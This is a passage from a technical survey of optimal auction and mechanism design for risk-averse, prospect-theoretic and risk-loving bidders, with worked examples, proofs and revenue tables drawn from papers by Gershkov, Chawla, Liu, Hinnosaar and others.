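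Winning probabilities can violate the constraint even when they are all below one. Suppose the seller wants each of two bidders with uniform values to win with probability 0.9 if their value is above 1/2, and never otherwise. He would have to sell 90% of the time. But one time in four neither bidder has a value above 1/2, so he can sell at most 75% of the time, and the highest winning probability he can offer is 0.75.

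### Why the seller cannot decide value by value

Myerson's seller can treat each combination of values separately, because a higher chance of winning for a bidder of value θ always earns him her virtual value. With a non-linear g, it earns him

θ − g′(Q(θ)) · (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)

per unit of probability. This marginal revenue depends on Q(θ), which is an average over all the values her rivals might have.

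In the running example, suppose a bidder with a value of 0.6 faces a rival with a value of 0.3. Her marginal revenue is 0.6 − 0.8Q(0.6), where Q(0.6) is her probability of winning across all the values the rival might have. If she loses at almost all the rival's other values, her marginal revenue is close to 0.6 and she should win. If she wins at almost all of them, it is close to −0.2 and the seller would rather keep the object. The seller therefore cannot decide whether she should win against a rival with a value of 0.3 without knowing what he will do at the rival's other values.

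The seller could instead choose Q(θ) directly for each value, as he does with one buyer. But raising Q at one value leaves less slack in the Border inequality for that value and for every lower one. The one-buyer rule violates the inequality for values above 2/3, where the left side would be 1/3 and the right side is only 5/18.

### The optimal allocation

Gershkov and colleagues solve the problem for bidders who have the same distribution of values and the same convex, differentiable g. Revenue is then concave in the winning probabilities. If an auction favours one bidder, the seller can average it with the versions that favour each of the others and earn at least as much. He can therefore treat all bidders alike without losing revenue.

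Their regularity condition is that marginal revenue at the efficient winning probability,

θ − g′(F(θ)ⁿ⁻¹) · (1 − F(θ))/f(θ),

must not decrease as θ rises. For risk-neutral bidders, this is Myerson's condition on virtual values. When it holds, two cutoffs L and H describe the optimal allocation:

- Below L, a bidder never wins. L is the value at which θf(θ)/(1 − F(θ)) reaches g′(0).
- Between L and H, she wins with the same probability as a single buyer would, which solves g′(Q) = θf(θ)/(1 − F(θ)).
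- Above H, the highest value wins, so Q(θ) = F(θ)ⁿ⁻¹. H is the value at which θf(θ)/(1 − F(θ)) reaches g′(F(θ)ⁿ⁻¹).

Between the cutoffs, the one-buyer rule gives bidders a lower probability of winning than the efficient allocation would, so the Border constraint has no effect. Above H, the seller would like to give bidders a higher probability than the efficient allocation does, but the constraint prevents this.

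The payments are the usual full-insurance ones, with V(θ) equal to the integral of g(Q) from L to θ. If bidders are risk-neutral, the auction is Riley and Samuelson's Santa Claus auction.

### The proof

There is one Border inequality for each θ, and Gershkov and colleagues deal with all of them together by attaching a price to each. Let Λ(θ) be the total price of the inequalities at θ and below, which are the ones that tighten when the seller raises Q(θ). Λ can be any function that is never negative and never decreases. Multiplying each inequality by its price and adding up gives

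∫₀¹ Λ(θ)[Q(θ) − F(θ)ⁿ⁻¹]f(θ) dθ ≤ 0

for every feasible Q. Subtracting this quantity from revenue can only make revenue larger. The seller therefore earns from one bidder at most

∫₀¹ {θQ(θ) − g(Q(θ))(1 − F(θ))/f(θ) − Λ(θ)[Q(θ) − F(θ)ⁿ⁻¹]} f(θ) dθ.

One can maximise this bound separately for each value, because the prices replace the Border constraint. We must then find prices for which the maximising Q is feasible. Gershkov and colleagues set Λ(θ) equal to marginal revenue at the efficient winning probability, or to zero where marginal revenue is negative. The regularity condition ensures that Λ does not decrease.

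Below H, the price is zero, and the best Q is the one-buyer probability. Above H, the derivative of the expression in braces with respect to Q is

[g′(F(θ)ⁿ⁻¹) − g′(Q)] · (1 − F(θ))/f(θ).

Since g is convex, this is positive when Q is below F(θ)ⁿ⁻¹ and negative when Q is above it, so the efficient probability is best. The allocation in the theorem therefore maximises the bound. It earns the bound because at every value either the price is zero or Q equals F(θ)ⁿ⁻¹, so no feasible allocation can earn more. Full insurance makes the allocation incentive compatible because Q rises with the bidder's value.

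The proof also shows that, under the regularity condition, the seller cannot gain by letting bidders with higher values win less often, which the one-buyer case left open. Full insurance sometimes allows such allocations, but the inequalities used here hold for any feasible Q, whether or not it is rising.

### Two examples with three bidders

Gershkov and colleagues work out the cutoffs for three bidders with uniform values and g(p) = p/2 + p²/2. Since g′(p) = 1/2 + p, the lower cutoff L solves θ/(1 − θ) = 1/2, so L = 1/3. The upper cutoff H solves θ/(1 − θ) = 1/2 + θ², so H = 0.397. A bidder whose value θ lies between L and H wins with probability θ/(1 − θ) − 1/2. At a value of 0.35, this probability is 0.04, compared with 0.12 under the efficient allocation.

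The seller keeps the object about 5% of the time, compared with 12.5% in Myerson's auction for three risk-neutral bidders. His revenue is 0.581 instead of 0.531.

With g(p) = p² and three bidders, there is no random region at all. The ratio θ/(1 − θ) is above 2θ² for every value between 0 and 1, so both cutoffs are zero and the highest value always wins. The seller earns

3∫₀¹ [θ³ − (1 − θ)θ⁴] dθ = 3(1/4 − 1/5 + 1/6) = 0.65,

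compared with 0.60 in a first-price auction and 0.50 in a second-price auction, both without reserves.

### The running example

With two bidders, marginal revenue at the efficient winning probability is θ − 2θ(1 − θ) = θ(2θ − 1). This falls until θ reaches 1/4, so the regularity condition fails for low values. The definition of H also needs care, because the theorem takes the lowest value at which θ/(1 − θ) is at least 2θ, and both are zero at θ = 0. A literal reading therefore gives H = 0 and the efficient allocation. Revenue is then 1/2, the figure in the 2020 draft by Gershkov and colleagues.

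But between 0 and 1/2 marginal revenue is negative, so the seller would do better to let these bidders win less often. The proof shows how much less. It uses marginal revenue only where it is positive, and the prices it needs are zero up to 1/2 and θ(2θ − 1) above. These never decrease, so the argument still works, with H = 1/2. The optimal allocation is

Q(θ) = θ/(2(1 − θ)) for θ below 1/2, and Q(θ) = θ above.

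A bidder contributes θQ − (1 − θ)Q² to revenue. Below 1/2 this equals θ²/(4(1 − θ)), which integrates to (ln 2 − 5/8)/4, or about 0.0170. Above 1/2 it equals θ³, which integrates to 15/64, or about 0.2344. Revenue from two bidders is therefore

2(0.0170 + 0.2344) = 5/32 + (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.503.

| Value | Chance of winning | Payment if she wins | Compensation if she loses | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
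| 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.389 | 0.011 | 0.122 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.541 | 0.059 | 0.301 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.643 | 0.157 | 0.483 |

A bidder with a value of 0.4 gets the same contract as a single buyer with that value. The seller keeps the object about 6% of the time, and only if both values are below 1/2.

The optimal mechanism earns about 10% more than a first-price auction with its best reserve, which earns 0.456. The 2020 draft reports a gain of 12.5%, but it compares its figure of 1/2 with the 4/9 from a first-price auction with no reserve. Nearly all of the 10% gain comes from insurance. A seller who insures both bidders and always awards the object to the one with the higher value earns within 0.003 of the optimum.

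Some real auctions, called premium auctions, also pay one or more of the highest losing bidders. Gershkov and colleagues note that these auctions date back to the Middle Ages and are still used to sell houses, land, boats and the stock of insolvent businesses. Their own mechanism compensates every loser above the lower cutoff, but as the table shows, only losers with high values receive much. Other economists have explained premiums differently, for instance as a way to encourage weak bidders to compete with strong ones.

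### More bidders and more risk aversion

An extra bidder never hurts the seller, because he could pick a bidder at random and ignore her. The next table gives revenue for uniform values and g(p) = p². With one bidder, both standard auctions amount to a fixed price of 1/2.

| Bidders | Second-price, reserve of 1/2 | First-price, best reserve | Optimal mechanism | Gain over first-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
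| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.275 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.503 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.531 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.778 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.861 | 0.883 | 2.5% |

The gain from the optimal mechanism becomes small when there are many bidders, because competition already makes the winner of a first-price auction pay close to her full value.

The lower cutoff L does not depend on the number of bidders, and neither does the winning probability at a given value in the random region. But the region itself shrinks. With more rivals, the efficient winning probability at any value falls, and it soon drops below what the one-buyer rule asks for. As n grows, H falls towards L, and in the limit the seller gives the object to the highest value above L. (In the ambiguity model that a later section describes, the two cutoffs coincide for any number of bidders.)

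More bidders also make the regularity condition easier to meet. Gershkov and colleagues show that if the hazard rate is increasing and the second derivative of g stays below e ≈ 2.72, the condition holds once n is large enough. For g(p) = p², the second derivative is 2, and three bidders are enough with uniformly distributed values.

As with one buyer, the seller excludes no more values than he would if bidders were risk-neutral. He also earns more from bidders who are more risk averse, meaning bidders whose g is lower at every p. He could leave them smaller payoffs with the same allocation, and choosing the best allocation for them can only raise his revenue further. With three bidders and uniform values, he earns 0.531 if g(p) = p, 0.581 if g(p) = p/2 + p²/2, and 0.650 if g(p) = p². Gershkov and colleagues add in their 2020 draft that, for a fixed allocation, winners pay more and losers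 receive less when bidders are more risk averse.

### Replacing the lottery with the rivals' values

A single buyer has to trust the seller to run the lottery honestly. With two or more bidders, he does not need a lottery.

A bidder cares only about Q(θ), her probability of winning averaged over her rivals' values, so those values can serve as the random draw. In the running example, the seller can announce that a bidder wins if and only if her rival's value is below Q(θ). A bidder with a value of 0.4 then wins if her rival's value is below 1/3, which happens with probability 1/3, as required, because values are uniform. If her rival's value is 0.37, nobody gets the object, and the seller pays the two of them about 0.02 in compensation. The two bidders never both win, because Q(θ) is never above θ.

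With n bidders and any distribution, the seller can award the object to the bidder with the highest value, θ, if the second-highest value, x, satisfies F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ < Q(θ), and otherwise keep it. In effect, he refuses to sell when the two highest values are low and close together. He still has to commit to this rule, but anyone who sees the reports can check whether he followed it. Gershkov and colleagues rely on other authors' general theorems, which guarantee that some deterministic rule produces the required winning probabilities but do not specify the rule.

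### When g is not convex

If bidders use the most pessimistic of several weighting functions, g may not be convex. Revenue is then no longer concave in the winning probabilities, and an auction that treats identical bidders differently might earn more. Gershkov and colleagues do not consider such auctions and look only for the best symmetric mechanism.

They treat it as a problem in optimal control, the theory of steering a quantity over time. Here value plays the part of time, the seller steers by choosing Q(θ), and the quantity to keep track of is the total winning probability he has given to values above θ. The conditions for an optimum resemble the proof for convex g. There must be a price Λ(θ) for winning probability such that

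- at each value, Q maximises θQ − g(Q)(1 − F(θ))/f(θ) − Λ(θ)Q;
- Λ never decreases as θ rises, and is constant over any range in which the Border inequalities are slack.

Such conditions are usually necessary but not sufficient for optimality. Gershkov and colleagues prove that here any non-decreasing Q that satisfies all the conditions is optimal, and that an optimal Q exists.

The optimal auction is much harder to find with several bidders than with one. With one buyer, the seller skips every winning probability at which g lies above its convex envelope ḡ, jumping from the lower end of the gap to the upper end. With several bidders, the efficient allocation gives some of them winning probabilities inside the gap. To jump across it, the seller would have to give some of these bidders more than their efficient probability. If bidders with higher values already win as often as the Border constraint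 permits, he has to take the extra probability from them.

Gershkov and colleagues therefore give bounds instead of a formula. Replacing g with ḡ never lowers revenue, so if ḡ satisfies the regularity condition, the theorem for convex g gives an upper bound. For a lower bound, they replace g(Q) with 1 − ḡ(1 − Q), which is at least as large. Revenue is then convex in Q, and if the hazard rate is increasing, the best allocation awards the object to the bidder with the highest value, provided that value is above a cutoff. This lower bound can be loose. In the running example, where g is convex, it is 0.376, while the optimum is 0.503. Computing the revenue from insuring bidders under the efficient allocation gives a better lower bound of 0.5.

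*A Theory of Auctions with Endogenous Valuations* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Strack, 2018) studies a convex case, in which risk-neutral bidders can invest before an auction to make the object worth more to them. A bidder who expects to win more often invests more, so her payoff is convex in her winning probability. Revenue is usually convex too, and the seller should give the object to the bidder with the highest value, if that value is above a cutoff.

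This follows because, among non-decreasing allocations that sell equally often, the Border constraint allows only those whose winning probabilities are no more spread out than under the efficient allocation. When revenue is convex, more spread raises it, so the seller wants as much as the constraint allows. With risk-averse bidders revenue is concave, and he prefers to give bidders with low values a small chance of winning instead of excluding them.

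### Bidders who are not alike

If bidders differ in their preferences or in the distribution of their values, the seller has to choose a separate Q for each of them. The Border constraint then has one inequality for every combination of the bidders' cutoffs. Under each inequality, the probability that the winner's value is above her cutoff cannot exceed the probability that at least one bidder's value is above that bidder's cutoff. With three bidders and 100 possible cutoffs for each, there are a million inequalities.

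Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2026), in *Reduced Forms*, show that if winning probabilities are non-decreasing and the Border inequality holds along one particular curve, it holds everywhere. To define the curve, they describe each bidder's value by its rank u = F(θ), which is uniform on [0, 1], and multiply the rank by the winning probability at that rank. The curve consists of the combinations of ranks at which this product is the same for every bidder. Where a winning probability jumps, the curve fills in the jump.

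Suppose, for example, that a bidder i of rank u wins with probability u^(1/αᵢ − 1), where αᵢ is between 0 and 1. Andreyanov and colleagues find that these probabilities are feasible if and only if the αᵢ add up to at most 1. So one of three bidders can win with probability u and the other two with probability u³ each, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. To do this, the seller can square the first bidder's rank, raise the others' ranks to the fourth power and award the object to the bidder with the highest result.

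The curve can also be used to find the optimal auction. With non-linear g, a bidder's marginal revenue depends on her winning probability, which depends on which rivals she beats, and that depends on their marginal revenues. Andreyanov and colleagues avoid this circularity by solving for the curve one point at a time. If the seller always sells, a bidder's winning probability at a point on the curve is the product of her rivals' ranks there. Setting the marginal revenues equal then gives enough equations to find the point.

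The method is easy to apply to a variant of the running example in which one bidder is risk-neutral and the other has g(p) = p². Let a be the risk-neutral bidder's value and b the risk-averse bidder's value at a point on the curve. The first then wins with probability b and the second with probability a. Their marginal revenues are equal if

2a − 1 = b − 2a(1 − b), or a = (1 + b)/(2(2 − b)).

Both marginal revenues reach zero when a and b are 1/2. Below 1/2, the seller excludes the risk-neutral bidder, as in Myerson's auction, but gives the risk-averse bidder the same probability of winning as if he were the only buyer.

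| Value | Risk-neutral bidder's chance of winning | Risk-averse bidder's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.6 | 0.636 | 0.571 |
| 0.8 | 0.846 | 0.750 |

The auction handicaps the risk-averse bidder when her value is high. If her value is 0.8, she loses to a risk-neutral rival with a value of 0.78. The seller earns 0.461 from this pair, compared with 0.417 from two risk-neutral bidders and 0.503 from two risk-averse ones.

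Andreyanov and colleagues find this reversal more generally. Their auction favours risk-averse bidders at low values and risk-neutral bidders at high values, because the cost of raising a bidder's winning probability Q is proportional to g′(Q). For a risk-neutral bidder, g′(Q) is always 1. For a risk-averse bidder with g(p) = p², it is 2Q, which is below 1 when she wins less than half the time and above 1 when she wins more often. With three bidders and uniform values, the switch comes at a value of about 0.707, whether one or two of them are risk-averse.

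When some marginal revenues are negative, their solution has the same form as the theorem for identical bidders. The seller follows the curve until marginal revenue reaches zero, and below that point gives each bidder the winning probability that would be best if she were the only bidder. If revenue is convex, he instead excludes each bidder whose value is below her own cutoff, and marginal revenue at the cutoff can differ between bidders. Excluding a bidder when her value is low leaves more winning probability for the others, so excluding her can be profitable even while her marginal revenue is still positive.

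Andreyanov and colleagues consider only allocations in which a bidder's winning probability rises with her value, although full insurance also permits some others. They also need their own regularity condition, which ensures that marginal revenue falls steadily along the curve. They leave open the case where it does not, in which the seller may have to treat a range of values alike, as Myerson does when he irons virtual values.

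## Prospect-theory and risk-seeking buyers

Every optimal auction described so far has included insurance, which is profitable because a risk-averse bidder never values a gamble above its mean. Many people do value some gambles above the mean, especially small chances of a large prize. A seller can charge them more for such a gamble than it costs him on average, so he gains by adding risk instead of removing it.

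### Inverse-S weighting

In cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A value function converts each gain or loss into utility, and separate weighting functions for gains and losses transform cumulative probabilities, as in rank-dependent utility. The usual weighting function has an inverse-S shape, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between, so it lies above p for small probabilities p and below p for large ones.

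Liu, Miller and Psomas (2021), in *Risk-Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect-Theoretic Buyer*, isolate the effect of probability weighting. They make utility linear in money and give a probability p of a loss the weight 1 − φ(1 − p), which together make the reference point irrelevant. The resulting model is dual utility with a φ that need not be convex.

A simple inverse-S function is φ(p) = 2p − 3p² + 2p³, which equals p at p = 1/2. A buyer with this φ values a 10% chance of 100 at 17.2 and a 90% chance of 100 at 82.8. She would also pay 17.2 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 100, so she buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

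The full-insurance proof relies on weak risk aversion to show that insurance never lowers revenue, and this step fails wherever φ(p) is above p. Suppose the buyer values an object at 100 and has a 10% chance of getting it for free. To insure her without changing her payoff, the seller must pay her 17.2 when she loses and charge her 82.8 when she wins, and he loses 7.2 on average. If her chance is 90%, he charges her 17.2 when she wins and pays her 82.8 when she loses, and he gains 7.2. (The proof also needs super-additivity to rule out lying, and that fails too, because φ is not convex.)

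A seller who may offer any gamble can earn much more than he would by leaving such a buyer uninsured. Suppose he offers a 10% chance of winning 100 and a 90% chance of losing 20.77. The buyer values this bet at zero, but it costs her 8.70 on average. Because her preferences are linear in money, a bet a thousand times as large is also worth zero to her and costs her 8,700 on average. The seller can give the object away to anyone who takes the bet and raise his revenue without limit by making the bet larger. Liu and colleagues show that this works whenever φ(p) is above p at some p where φ(p) is below 1.

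Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012), in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, show that when consumers have prospect theory preferences with curved value functions, for any gamble there is another that makes both the firm and the consumer better off, so no equilibrium exists. The result holds under conditions that nearly all functional forms in the literature satisfy.

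Capping a buyer's losses at the object's value to her does not protect her from repeated offers. Liu and colleagues describe a seller who asks the buyer for her value and then offers her a long series of small bets that each look favourable to her. When her losses reach the value she reported, he stops and gives her the object. She is willing to report her true value because she expects to win money on the bets.

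To get a meaningful optimum, one has to restrict either the buyer's preferences or the mechanisms.

### A risk-averse buyer whom the seller cannot compensate

*Revenue Maximization with an Uncertainty-Averse Buyer* (Chawla, Goldner and colleagues, 2018) considers a single buyer who has dual utility with a convex φ, like the bidders in earlier sections, but it does not allow the seller to pay her. The seller therefore cannot compensate her for losing.

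Chawla and colleagues prove that the seller can do no better than a menu of chances to buy. Each option (x, p) gives the buyer the object with probability x and charges her p only if she gets it, as in Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser's possibly-final offers. A buyer with a value θ above p values the option at φ(x)(θ − p), where φ(x) is the weight she gives to probability x. This is linear in θ. The worth of an option with random prices is concave in θ, because as θ rises, some of her bad outcomes become good ones and get less weight. The proof replaces the buyer's payoff under any mechanism with the highest convex function that is nowhere above it. A menu of linear options can produce any such function, and that menu earns at least as much as the original mechanism.

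When values are uniform and φ(p) = p², a seller who offers a 50% chance to buy at 3/8 alongside the fixed price of 1/2 raises revenue from 0.25 to 25/96, or about 0.260. Buyers with values between 3/8 and 13/24 choose the 50% chance, and those with higher values pay 1/2.

In general the best menu has no explicit formula, but the running example can be solved. Describe each option by its decision weight s = x² and by t(s) = sp. A buyer with value θ picks the s that maximises sθ − t(s), so t′(s) = θ. Substituting this into expected revenue and integrating by parts gives

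t(1) + t(1)²/4 − ∫₀¹ [t′(s)²/s^(1/2) − 3t(s)²/(8s^(5/2))] ds.

For a given t(1), the integral is smallest when t(s) is proportional to s^m, with m = (3 + √3)/4. The best price for buying with certainty, t(1), is then about 0.536, and revenue is 2 − √3, or about 0.268. Buyers with values above 0.634 buy with certainty at t(1). A buyer with a lower value θ buys at 0.845θ with probability (θ/0.634)^2.73.

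The full-insurance mechanism that Gershkov and colleagues derive for the same buyer earns 0.275. The two compare as follows.

| Value | Chance, losers compensated | Expected payment | Chance, losers get nothing | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.122 | 0.284 | 0.096 |
| 0.6 | 0.750 | 0.383 | 0.860 | 0.436 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.549 | 1 | 0.536 |

A seller who cannot compensate losers bears the cost of the risk he creates, because buyers pay less for a risky option. He therefore gives a buyer with a value of 0.6 a better chance of getting the good than he would if he could compensate her for losing. He still gets nearly three quarters of the extra revenue that randomisation can add to the revenue from a fixed price.

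### When the seller does not know the weighting function

A seller rarely knows the buyer's weighting function φ. Chawla and colleagues therefore look for risk-robust mechanisms, which earn, for every φ in some family, at least a fixed share of the most a seller who knew φ could earn, again without paying the buyer.

A fixed price is the obvious candidate, since a buyer who faces no risk behaves the same way whatever her φ. It can do badly only if she is extremely risk averse. When values lie between 1 and H, the seller can extract all but a fraction of order ε of the buyer's average value with another mechanism if φ(1 − ε) is at most 2^(−H/ε). With H = 2 and ε = 0.1, the buyer would have to give a 90% chance a weight of less than one in a million. Chawla and colleagues call such preferences unrealistic.

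For less extreme buyers, they show that the best fixed price earns at least (1 − x)φ(x) times the optimum, for any x and any distribution of values. The proof splits the revenue of the optimal menu in two:

- Buyers who get a chance of at most x bring in at most a share x of the total. Otherwise the seller could divide all their chances by x and earn more than the optimum.
- To bound the revenue from the others, replace every chance q in the menu with φ(q) and offer it to a risk-neutral buyer. She makes the same choices, and for chances above x the seller keeps at least a share φ(x) of his revenue. But no menu earns more from a risk-neutral buyer than the best fixed price.

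For φ(p) = p², the best choice is x = 2/3, which guarantees that the fixed price earns at least 4/27 (about 15%) of the optimum, whatever the distribution of values. With uniform values, it earns 93% of the optimal 0.268.

A menu of chances is also somewhat robust to underestimating the buyer's risk aversion. If she is more risk averse than the seller assumed, in the sense that the ratio of her true φ to the assumed one rises with p, she never switches to an option with a lower price, so revenue does not fall. Without this ratio condition, revenue can fall sharply, as in Chawla and colleagues' example of a menu that earns about 3/4 from one buyer and almost nothing from another whose φ is nowhere higher.

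### Selling in two periods

The robustness disappears when the seller has a second object to sell later. In Chawla and colleagues' model, the buyer knows her value for the first object but learns her value for the second only in the next period. The seller offers pairs of prices in which a higher price now comes with a lower price later. The seller may not charge her more for either object than it is worth to her.

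In the running example, a promise of the second object for free is worth ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² dθ = 1/3 to the buyer in advance, compared with 1/2 for a risk-neutral buyer. If her first value is high enough, she will therefore pay up to 1/3 more for the first object in return for this promise. Let W be the advance worth of getting the second object for free. Revenue cannot exceed what two separate fixed prices earn plus the average of the smaller of W and her first value. In the example, this bound is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.278 = 0.778. A seller who knows φ can always earn at least half of the bound with a menu of price pairs.

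If the seller does not know φ, no menu of price pairs guarantees him any fixed share of the best revenue, even when every possible weighting function is moderate enough for the fixed-price guarantee to apply in a single sale. To charge buyers nearly their full first values, he has to match every rise in the first price with a later discount that they consider worthwhile. Very risk-averse buyers put a low value on discounts that depend on an uncertain future value. A menu that suits both them and nearly risk-neutral buyers therefore needs such large discounts that the second price falls to zero before the first price is high enough.

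### Many objects and any weighting function

Liu and colleagues allow φ to have any shape, including an inverse S, and restrict the mechanism instead. Their single buyer has independent values for several objects and values a bundle at the sum of its parts. Earlier work had shown that, with a risk-neutral buyer, a seller can always earn at least a sixth of the optimal revenue by either pricing each object separately or setting one price for the whole bundle, whichever earns more. Neither scheme involves risk, so the seller's revenue does not depend on φ, and he needs to know only the distribution of values to choose between them and set prices.

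The question is then how much a seller who knows φ could gain by randomising. The answer depends on what he may randomise.

| What the seller may randomise | Condition on φ | Share that simple prices guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The bundle, at a fixed price, if the possible bundles are nested | φ has an inverse | 1/6 |
| The payment, which is never negative, for a fixed bundle | φ(p) ≤ 1 − α(1 − p) | α/6 |
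| Whether a bundle is sold at its stated price | φ(p) ≥ βp | β/6 |

For the inverse-S function above, both α and β are 7/8, so none of these kinds of randomisation can raise revenue by more than a seventh over what a risk-neutral buyer would pay. A seller can therefore exploit inverse-S buyers mainly when it can offer prizes. For φ(p) = p², the best β is zero, so the last guarantee gives no bound, although Chawla and colleagues' bound still covers the sale of one object.

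Random payments help the seller only if the buyer is optimistic at some probabilities. Suppose φ(p) = p^(1/3) and the value of a single object is uniform. The seller can offer the object free with high probability and charge a very large sum otherwise. As he makes the large payment rarer and larger, his revenue approaches 3/4, which is three times what a fixed price earns and more than the object's average value.

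When a seller offers random bundles at a fixed price, whether he can earn more than the risk-neutral optimum depends on how buyers rank the outcomes. If the bundles are nested, meaning each contains the one before it, all buyers rank them in the same order. The seller then gains nothing, because he can only relabel a probability p as φ(p). If the bundles are not nested, buyers can rank the same outcomes differently and so give them different weights.

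Liu and colleagues give an example with two objects, each worth 1 or 3 with equal probability. The buyer ignores any gain with a probability of at most 1/2 and treats a probability of at least 3/4 as certainty. The seller offers both objects for 4, or an independent 1/2 chance of each for 1. The 1/2 chances give the buyer at least one object with probability 3/4, so they are worth 1 to a buyer who values both objects at 1. They are also worth only 1 to a buyer with values of 3 and 1, because she ignores the 1/2 chance of getting her favourite. She therefore has no reason to prefer them to buying both objects for 4. The seller earns 3.25, compared with 3 from a risk-neutral buyer. For random bundles of this kind, the known guarantee worsens very quickly as the number of objects grows, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether a constant share is possible.

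### Buyers who like large risks

Buyers can also be risk-seeking without weighting probabilities, if the pain of a loss grows more slowly than the loss. Hinnosaar (2018), in *On the Impossibility of Protecting Risk-takers*, calls an expected-utility maximiser asymptotically risk-loving if u(−T)/T approaches zero as the payment T grows, whatever the buyer's attitude to smaller sums. The condition holds, for example, for a buyer whose utility has a lower limit because a safety net would support her after a disaster.

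With at least two such bidders, the seller can earn unlimited revenue without randomising, by running an auction in which the highest bidder wins and the losers pay nothing. The winner gets the object for free if the second-highest bid is below a threshold that depends on her own bid, and otherwise pays a large sum T. The seller sets the threshold so that bidders bid their values.

Suppose there are two bidders with uniform values who judge gains and losses by their size, except that no loss feels worse to them than a loss of 1. If T is at least 2, the right threshold for a winning bid of b is ln(1 + b). A bidder with a value of 0.8 gets the object for free if her rival's value is below 0.588 and pays T if it is between 0.588 and 0.8. Raising T above 2 does not make this gamble less attractive to her, so the seller can raise it without making the payment less likely. His expected revenue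 is 0.227T, or 2.27 if T is 10 and 22.7 if T is 100.

A risk-neutral bidder would be indifferent to T, because the chance of paying would fall in proportion as T grew. Hinnosaar proves that revenue is unbounded if and only if bidders are asymptotically risk-loving. The seller can set the thresholds without knowing bidders' preferences or the distribution of values, by using a fixed fraction of the winning bid. Bidders then adjust their bids until the outcome is the same.

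Hinnosaar extends the theorem to prospect theory. The condition is then that, for every c, the weight on a chance c/T of a loss, multiplied by the disutility of losing T, approaches zero as T grows. He writes that the functional forms in the literature satisfy this condition, but Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates do not. Near zero, their weight on a loss behaves like p^0.69, and the disutility of losing T behaves like T^0.88, so the product grows like T^0.19. A buyer with these preferences fears a small chance of a huge loss too much to enter the auction on terms that profit the seller. The seller can still exploit her by selling small chances of a large gain, but then has to pay out prizes.

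An upper limit T on payments makes revenue finite, as do bidders' budgets. But revenue then depends more on the limit than on what the object is worth. If two bidders with uniform values have utility u(x) = e^x − 1, Hinnosaar's auction with a reserve of 1/2 earns 0.73 when T is 2, more than the object is worth on average to the bidder who values it most. When T is 5, it earns 1.60, more than the object could be worth to anyone. Regulators would find it hard to choose a limit, because they don't know what the object is worth either, and a low limit would prevent sales of valuable objects. Hinnosaar knows of no seller who uses such an auction.

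### The best mechanism under a payment limit

Nikolova, Pountourakis and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Mechanism Design with Risk-loving Agents*, find the optimal mechanism when payments must lie between zero and a limit z and buyers have the utility function u(x) = e^(αx) − 1, up to scale. For a single buyer, it is one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a random price of either zero or z. Any price in between can be replaced with a lottery over zero and z that has the same mean, which the buyer prefers.

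With α = 1, z = 2 and a uniform value, the buyer pays 2 with probability 0.414 and otherwise pays nothing. She accepts if her value is above 0.443, even though the average price is 0.828. Revenue is 0.461, compared with 0.25 from a risk-neutral buyer. The menu of chances that exploits a risk-averse buyer has no use here, because the seller profits directly from the randomness and does not need it to deter imitation.

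With several buyers, the optimal mechanism is a "loser-pay" auction. The winner gets the object for free, and each loser who bid above the reserve pays z with some probability and nothing otherwise. Because the buyers' utility is convex, a payment hurts them less when they are worse off, so the seller charges the losers. This is the reverse of full insurance.

In one of Nikolova and colleagues' examples, two buyers each value the object at 0 or 1 with equal probability. For α = 0.2 and z = 10, a buyer who reports 1 and loses pays 10 with probability 0.77. On average, the seller earns 1.92, although the object is worth only 0.75 to the buyer who gets it. The auction is optimal only if z is large enough relative to buyers' taste for risk, since otherwise losers could not pay enough. The auction's simple form also depends on exponential utility. With a quadratic utility function, the seller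 should offer even a single buyer at least one more option.

The models reach different conclusions largely because they allow different payments.

| Model | Preferences | Payments allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gershkov and colleagues | Dual utility, convex φ | Any | Full insurance |
| Chawla and colleagues | Dual utility, convex φ | None to the buyer | Menu of chances to buy |
| Azevedo and Gottlieb | Prospect theory | Any | Unbounded revenue |
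| Liu and colleagues | Dual utility, φ of any shape | None to the buyer, and limited randomisation | Simple prices earn a guaranteed share |
| Hinnosaar | Asymptotically risk-loving | None to the buyer, no upper limit | Unbounded revenue |
| Nikolova and colleagues | Exponential, risk-loving | Between zero and a limit | Random price or loser-pay auction |

In all of these models the seller creates the risk, but recent work also applies dual utility to insurance markets, where buyers already face a risk and know more about it than the seller. In *Price Impact of Insurance* (2025), an insurer commits to a menu of contracts for such buyers, with φ(p) = p² as an example of risk aversion. *Implementability in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection* (2026) studies menus from which each buyer picks one contract, when the distribution of her loss depends on her private information. Both papers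 rely on the cash invariance of dual utility, as the full-insurance proof does.

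## Loss aversion, ambiguity and wishful thinking

A seller can use cash to compensate bidders for losing an auction only if they treat the object and money as parts of one total, as they do under dual utility. The seller cannot use cash to insure a bidder who feels the loss of the object separately from any gain in money. Other bidders may handle known probabilities well but be unsure, or too optimistic, about how much their rivals value the object.

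### Loss aversion over the object and money

In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, a bidder compares what she gets with what she might have got. If she makes this comparison for her total payoff, one of the g functions already tabulated describes her preferences, and the full-insurance theorem of Gershkov and colleagues applies.

Eisenhuth (2010), in *Auction Design with Loss Averse Bidders*, assumes instead that she makes the comparison twice, once for the object and once for money. If she loses the auction, she feels the loss of the object even though she has saved her bid. If she wins, she feels the loss of the money. Let κ be the extra weight she puts on losses of the object compared with gains, and μ the extra weight for money. Her payoff is then

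V(θ) = θg(Q(θ)) − T(θ) − μD(θ), where g(Q) = Q − κQ(1 − Q).

D(θ) is half the average absolute difference between two independent draws of her payment, so it is zero if she always pays the same amount. The function g is the one in the table, with κ = λ − 1.

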